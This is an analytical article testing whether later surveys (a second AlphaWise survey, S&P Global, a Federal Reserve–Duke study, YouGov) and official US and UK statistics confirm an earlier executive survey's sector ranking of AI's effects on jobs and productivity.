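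Competition between firms that use AI and firms that don't also distorts the comparison. When a supplier using AI wins a contract from one without it, the first may hire and the second may cut staff. Both changes make AI look better for employment than it is, because some of the resulting job losses are counted in the comparison group. To detect this, researchers would also need to check whether total employment fell more in places or lines of business where AI spread faster.

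By late 2025 it may have been difficult to find large companies that did not use AI. Researchers could instead compare companies that started using it at different times, such as 2023 and 2025, and see whether employment in each group changed after it started. Payroll or social security records would be better for this than executives' memories, because they show how many people a company employed without requiring anyone to explain why.

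AlphaWise accepted only companies that had used AI for at least a year, so it presumably turned others away. Those companies may have been a rough comparison group, and AlphaWise would have needed only two extra questions to find out how many people they employed at the time and a year earlier.

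## Do later surveys and official statistics show the same pattern?

Later evidence does not confirm the ranking of the five sectors, mainly because none of it covers the same five. As in the first survey, British companies report worse effects on jobs than German ones, and small companies report better effects than large ones. The productivity gains are less evident. Official American figures for the year to mid-2026 show output per worker almost flat in hospitals and falling sharply in trucking.

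### The second survey

In May 2026 Pound Sterling Live reported the results of AlphaWise's second survey, which covered banking, software, tech hardware, semiconductors and professional services.

| | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated | 11% | 12% |
| Not backfilled | 12% | 15% |
| New hires | 18% | 22% |
| Net job loss | 4% | 5% |
| Net job loss, UK | 8% | 6% |
| Net job loss, Germany | 4% | -1% (a gain) |
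| Productivity gain | 11.5% | 9.6% |
| Productivity gain, UK | 11.5% | 10.3% |

The difference between a 4% and a 5% net loss means very little. If the second survey was about as large as the first, and companies' answers varied as much as assumed earlier, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 1.8 percentage points.

The 1.9-point productivity gap is more than twice its margin of error. Its direction is surprising because software developers were among the first workers to use AI heavily, yet executives in software, banking and chips reported smaller gains than executives at supermarkets and car makers. Technology companies may have made their easiest improvements before the 12 months in question. Their executives may also measure productivity more carefully, which would make them less likely to overestimate gains.

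In Morgan Stanley's August chart of ten sectors, all five from the second survey rank below all five from the first, if the earlier matching of values to surveys is correct. On that matching, the second survey's sectors gained between 8.2% and about 10.4%, while real estate, which came last in the first survey, gained 10.6%.

The public accounts of the second survey don't give job figures by sector, so they don't show whether banks lost more jobs than chip makers. No sector appears in both surveys, so the second can't be used to test whether autos really did worst or real estate best. Morgan Stanley was still using the same ten sectors in August, and there is no sign that it has published a third survey.

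### Germany without its car makers

Germany's result improved by five points between the surveys, slightly more than chance would explain with about 187 executives in each. The simplest explanation is that the second survey left out the car industry.

If car companies made up a fifth of each country's first sample and lost 13% of their jobs in both Germany and the UK, the other four sectors would have lost about 2% in Germany and 7% in the UK. This is fairly close to the second survey's results, a 1% gain in Germany and a 6% loss in the UK. Much of the German job loss in the first survey may therefore have come from the car industry, while the British losses seem to extend across many sectors.

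The productivity results by country changed more than this. Britain's 10.3% was the highest gain in the second survey, although Australia and Japan had both reported larger gains than Britain in the first. If AlphaWise surveyed the same five countries, Australia's gain fell from 14% to 10.3% or less. Morgan Stanley's strategists think Britain came first because AI is spreading faster there and companies care more about productivity, especially in software and banking. That may be right, but Britain did not rank first a few months earlier.

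The second survey also suggests a change in the United States, where companies in banking and technology probably lost jobs too. If the five countries counted equally toward the average loss of 5%, the three without published figures (the United States, Japan and Australia) lost almost 7% of jobs on average. For American companies to have gained 2% again, those in Japan and Australia would need to have lost about 11% on average.

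### American industries with the most AI

In April 2026 Morgan Stanley published an analysis that seemed to contradict its own survey. Its economists, led by chief US economist Michael Gapen, compared output per employee in each American industry with the industry's exposure to AI. *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the most exposed quarter of industries contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2.4% growth in productivity during 2025, up from 0.7 points a year earlier.

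Employment followed similar trends in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity grew faster in the exposed industries because their output grew faster while their employment growth stagnated. Morgan Stanley's *AI and Jobs* (2026), published two weeks before Lichtenberg's article, likewise describes employment as strong even in exposed industries. It reports signs of displacement mainly among workers aged 22 to 27, and those signs weakened when the economists used the bank's own measures of automation.

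This hardly conflicts with the first survey's results for the United States, where companies reported a net gain of jobs. The survey's 4% loss came from the other four countries, which the economists did not study.

The two studies also looked at different industries. The economists' most exposed group includes data processing, software and securities trading, none of which the first survey covered. The second survey's industries are a closer match, and its 5% net job loss is harder to reconcile with stable employment.

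Both could still be true, because an industry contains many companies that AlphaWise would not have interviewed. In an industry with 1,000 workers, for example, 300 might work at companies that have used AI for a year. If those companies cut 5% of their staff and the rest of the industry grows by 2%, the industry loses 15 jobs and adds 14. Total employment barely changes, even though every executive AlphaWise interviewed might truthfully report job losses.

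#### The November update

The economists' conclusion about jobs changed within about six months. In an update on 6 November 2026, they found that roughly half of the most exposed industries were now losing jobs, according to 东方财富网's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a Chinese digest of bank research. The update covers 64 industries, 12 of which the economists class as highly exposed.

| Group of industries | Growth in output per employee, year to mid-2026 |
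|---|---|
| High exposure to AI | 6.8% |
| Medium exposure | 0.8% |
| Low exposure | -0.7% |
| All industries | 2.4% |

The 12 highly exposed industries accounted for 2.0 of the 2.4 points. These figures measure output per employee and don't account for changes in working hours, so they differ slightly from the official measure of labor productivity.

Data processing and software were cutting jobs faster while their output grew rapidly, as one would expect if AI were replacing workers. 新浪网's *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026), another Chinese account of the update, reports that the economists considered these cuts, and job losses in lending, probably related to AI. But 东方财富网 notes that the weak housing market may explain the lending losses. Employment also fell in private education and company management, probably for other reasons.

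Several exposed industries did not show this pattern. Securities firms increased both output and employment. Law firms hired more people while their output stagnated, and computer makers hired faster while their output fell.

Morgan Stanley's economists therefore treat displacement as a local effect that the wider job market can absorb. They attribute most of the productivity growth to capital deepening, meaning workers have more equipment and software, which comes largely from investment in AI infrastructure. They see little evidence that companies across the economy have used AI to reorganize their work.

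That conclusion is a serious problem for the first survey. Supermarkets and hospitals do not build data centers for AI companies, so their gains of 11% or 12% would have to come from the kind of reorganization that the economists cannot yet see.

### Hospitals, trucking and stores

The update also includes official figures for industries similar to three of the sectors in the first survey. 中金在线's *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the changes in output per worker for the year to mid-2026.

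| Sector in the first survey | Gain executives reported (inferred) | Closest American industry | Official change in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 12.3% | Hospitals | +0.3% |
| Transportation | 11% to 12% | Trucking | -11.4% |
| Staples retail | 11% to 12% | General merchandise stores | -11.8% |

These comparisons are rough. The survey's health care and transportation sectors cover much more than hospitals and trucking. General merchandise stores include chains such as Walmart, but American statistics count ordinary supermarkets separately. The survey also covers five countries and an earlier period, and it measures only AI's effect, whereas official figures reflect everything that happened to an industry.

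Falls of more than 11% in a single year must have causes other than AI. A trucking company with fewer loads to carry will have lower output per driver until it cuts staff, however good its planning software is. So the trucking and retail figures do not show that AI failed to help.

The hospital figure is more informative because hospitals did not suffer a similar collapse. If a quarter of hospital employees worked for employers that gained 12.3% from AI, that alone would raise productivity across all hospitals by about 3%. Productivity rose by only 0.3%, so something else would have to have reduced it by almost 3% in the same year. If half of employees worked for such employers, the offsetting decline would have to be about 6%. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the executives' estimates were too high, or that gains in billing and insurance did not extend to hospital wards.

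中金在线 gives no figure for real estate or car makers. Its industry figures cover productivity, not employment, so they can't be used to check the survey's ranking of job losses. Total American employment was still growing in October 2026, when employers added 165,000 jobs and the unemployment rate fell slightly to 4.14%, according to figures from the French bank Natixis in 东方财富网.

Technology companies rank much higher in the official data. Output per worker rose by 27% in data processing and internet publishing and by about 9% in both software publishing and computer systems design. The official ranking is close to the reverse of AlphaWise's, in which executives in the technology-heavy second group reported smaller gains than those in the first.

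Over a longer period, the information sector, which includes software publishing, telecoms and data processing, shows the same combination of growth and job cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) calculates from official data that the sector's output rose by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while its payroll employment fell by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by 50%.

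AI cannot explain all of that. Human Resources Director cites a Financial Times analysis by John Burn-Murdoch, who dates the turn to 2022, when interest rates rose, well before today's AI agents existed. Companies that had overhired during the pandemic would have become more productive just by cutting staff.

Goldman Sachs economists compared AI use across American industries outside manufacturing. Industries that used AI more had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment, and both relationships were statistically significant. This is some support for a link between AI and job losses, although a correlation can't show which caused which. The findings also don't apply to car makers, because the comparison left out manufacturing.

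The effect also appears to be small. Joseph Briggs of Goldman estimated that employment in the most exposed industries was about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months. Hiring to build AI infrastructure roughly offset this shortfall. American employers nevertheless cited AI for 120,136 job cuts announced in the first nine months of 2026, about 21% of the total. That count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, records the reasons companies give, so it has the same weakness as AlphaWise's survey.

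### Britain's missing productivity boom

AlphaWise's estimates are hard to reconcile with Burn-Murdoch's finding that the American rise in productivity barely shows up in the UK, Canada or continental Europe. British executives reported productivity gains of 11.5% in the first survey, almost the same as American executives, and 10.3% in the second, more than the Americans.

The official job figures fit the survey better. In April 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) reported that the number of employees on payrolls had fallen by 74,000 in a year. Vacancies had fallen by 65,000 to 711,000, the lowest since 2021. Pound Sterling Live quotes these figures alongside the second survey and treats them as signs of a weaker job market that AI could be weakening further.

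The UK has roughly 30 million employees, so the loss of 74,000 payroll jobs is a fall of only about 0.25%. If companies like those in the first survey employed a tenth of those people and lost a net 8% of their jobs, they would have shed 240,000. Other employers would have had to add about 166,000 to bring the total loss down to 74,000. That is possible, but the 8% could not have applied to most British employers unless the rest were hiring at an extraordinary rate.

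The fall of about 8% in vacancies fits the survey's emphasis on unfilled positions, but higher labor costs could explain it equally well. The figures are national totals, so they do not show whether British retailers did better or worse than hospitals or property companies.

### What S&P Global's minus five measures

S&P Global, a financial data company, also asked businesses about AI's effect on employment and got a result of -5. This does not mean a 5% loss of jobs, so it does not confirm the AlphaWise figures.

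In *The AI and labor landscape 2026*, De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026) subtract the percentage of companies where AI reduced the number of employees from the percentage where it increased the number. If 7% of companies added staff because of AI, 12% cut staff and the rest saw no change, the result is -5 points. The size of each change does not affect the result. If the companies that cut staff each cut 2%, and those that added staff each added 10%, the result would still be -5 points, even though total employment would have risen by almost 0.5%, assuming equal-sized companies.

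The data come from a special survey added to S&P's Purchasing Managers' Index, which tracks business conditions in many countries. S&P published the report in June 2026, but the data are from November 2025 and cover nearly the same period as AlphaWise's first survey. Companies could take part without being established users of AI. Only 28% worldwide planned to invest in AI in the following year, compared with 64% in Germany and 51% in the UK.

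The employment balance had been zero in 2024, so AI's effect on jobs became somewhat worse in 2025. The productivity balance rose from +21 to +40 over the same period. This means many more companies reported a gain, but not that the average gain doubled.

Manufacturing had an employment balance of -7 and services had -6. The direction is consistent with the AlphaWise ranking, in which car makers did worse than four mostly service sectors, but a one-point gap is very small. Manufacturing also includes many industries besides car making, from textiles to chemicals.

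The sector figures are also slightly odd. The overall balance of -5 is better than that of either manufacturing or services, and the overall productivity balance of +40 is higher than both of theirs (+35 and +38). An average of two groups cannot lie outside their range, so S&P probably calculated the overall and sector figures from different sets of companies or with different weights. A one-point gap between sectors is therefore weak evidence of a difference, since the overall figure is at least one point outside their range.

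Administrative jobs made up 23% of the jobs on S&P's list of those that AI made redundant, production and manufacturing 11%, and warehousing and logistics only 2%. The low share for warehousing and logistics is consistent with small losses in transportation. But the list is only a rough guide to losses by sector, because most of the affected work was in offices, which every sector has.

The results by country are closer to AlphaWise's. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report a balance of -6 in the UK and -2 in Germany, the same order as in both AlphaWise surveys. But Japan's balance was roughly neutral, while Japanese executives in the first AlphaWise survey reported a 7% net loss.

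Company size matters in both surveys. Small companies told S&P they expected, on balance, that AI would increase their staff in 2026 (a balance of +3), while large ones expected a decrease (-13). In AlphaWise's first survey, the smallest companies also gained jobs, but the worst losses were at companies with 501 to 1,000 employees, not the very largest.

S&P also compared headcounts at the 1,200 large companies in one of its stock indexes and reports that 83% had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. That share is surprisingly high for a year without a global recession, so it deserves some caution. If it is roughly right, far more companies shrank than blamed AI for shrinking, as De Lima and colleagues argue.

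### The Federal Reserve survey by sector

Baslandze and colleagues, from two Federal Reserve banks and Duke University, surveyed 734 American financial executives near the end of 2025, including some at companies with little or no AI. Their survey measures jobs in percentages and numbers of people, so it can be compared with AlphaWise more directly than S&P's can.

On average, these executives thought AI had reduced their employment by 0.01% in 2025, at large and small companies alike. American executives in the AlphaWise survey had reported a 2% net gain in employment over roughly the same period. Neither survey found that AI had reduced employment much in the United States by late 2025.

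The executives expected larger effects in 2026. Baslandze and colleagues turned their forecasts into national totals for four broad groups of industries.

| Group | Expected change in jobs in 2026 because of AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-skill services | -271,000 | -444,000 to -99,000 |
| Finance | -111,000 | -148,000 to -74,000 |
| Low-skill services | -62,000 | -209,000 to +86,000 |
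| Manufacturing and construction | -58,000 | -124,000 to +9,000 |

High-skill services and finance account for about three-quarters of the expected loss. The estimates for the other two groups are too uncertain to rule out zero change. This pattern looks very different from the AlphaWise ranking, in which a manufacturing sector did worst.

Car makers could still be an exception within manufacturing. About a million Americans make vehicles and parts, and the earlier estimate for autos outside Europe was a net job loss of 8%. If that rate applied to the whole American industry for a year, it would lose 80,000 jobs, more than these executives expected all of manufacturing and construction to lose. The confidence interval allows for such a loss, but only if the rest of manufacturing and construction lost fairly few jobs.

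Autos are also unlikely to have the largest job losses, given the kind of work executives expected AI to replace. They mentioned AI replacing office and administrative work twice as often as improving it. For production jobs, such as assembly and machining, they mentioned improvement about three times as often as replacement. A car company could cut many office jobs because of AI, but its factory workers would be relatively safe unless it had too few orders.

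Among the AlphaWise sectors, retail and transportation probably belong mostly to low-skill services, where the expected loss could easily be zero. Health care and real estate have no separate results.

As in AlphaWise's results, company size made a clear difference. Companies with at least 500 employees expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% in 2026, while smaller companies expected it to increase theirs by 0.08%. The direction matches both AlphaWise's and S&P's findings, but the changes are far smaller than in AlphaWise's sample of established AI users.

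The productivity results agree with the official statistics. Executives in finance and high-skill services expected the largest gains from AI in 2026, a little over 2% when calculated from revenue and employment. Executives in manufacturing and low-skill services expected less. If the executives AlphaWise surveyed had followed the same pattern, the second survey should have produced the larger gains.

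### Workers who were never hired

In the AlphaWise surveys, companies reduced staff largely by not filling positions, a result that fits other evidence better than the sector ranking does. Unfilled positions made up 12 of the 23 points of gross job loss in the first survey and 15 of 27 in the second.

Companies may also use AI instead of hiring people. De Lima and colleagues quote someone at a very small American education and training business who thought many companies were doing this with young workers and expected a skills shortage within a few years. This is only one person's impression, but AlphaWise's categories could easily miss jobs lost this way.

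Suppose a company with 100 analysts usually replaces the ten who leave each year and creates five new posts. This year it replaces only seven and creates none, so it hires eight fewer people than usual. AlphaWise would count the three positions that were not backfilled but miss the five posts that were never created. The survey could therefore understate AI's effect at companies that would otherwise have grown.

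Hiring and layoffs were both low in the wider American job market in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs expected this "low-hire, low-fire" pattern to last another year. In such a market, people with jobs tend to keep them and job seekers wait longer, with or without AI.

A survey of workers also suggests that few had lost jobs directly to AI. In the summer of 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 3% said yes. Roughly 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). By comparison, American companies in AlphaWise's first survey had eliminated or left unfilled 17% of positions in 12 months.

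Most of that difference may not be a contradiction, because many of the workers have employers that barely use AI, and the 17% includes vacancies left unfilled. Some people may also not know why their employer let them go. But the 17% would be hard to believe if it measured dismissals across the economy.

### How each source compares with the first ranking

| Source | Measure | Sectors | Result | Does it support the ranking? |
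|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second AlphaWise survey, May 2026 | Executives' reports of AI's effect on jobs and productivity | Banking, software, tech hardware, semiconductors, professional services | 5% net job loss; 9.6% productivity gain | Cannot tell: no sectors in common |
| Morgan Stanley's economists, April and November 2026 | Official US output per employee, and employment | 64 industries | Gains mostly in 12 AI-exposed industries, about half of them now losing jobs | Jobs: cannot tell. Productivity: no, since hospitals gained only 0.3% |
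| S&P Global, data from November 2025 | Share of companies adding staff because of AI minus share cutting | Manufacturing and services | -7 and -6 points | Very weakly, for autos only |
| Federal Reserve and Duke researchers, late 2025 | Executives' forecasts of AI's effect on US jobs in 2026 | Four broad groups | Largest losses in high-skill services and finance | No, though cars have no separate figure |
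| UK Office for National Statistics, April 2026 | Employees on payrolls and vacancies | National totals | 74,000 fewer employees and 65,000 fewer vacancies in a year | Cannot tell |
| YouGov, summer 2026 | Workers' own reports of losing a job to AI since 2023 | American workers in general | About 3% had lost a job to AI | Cannot tell |
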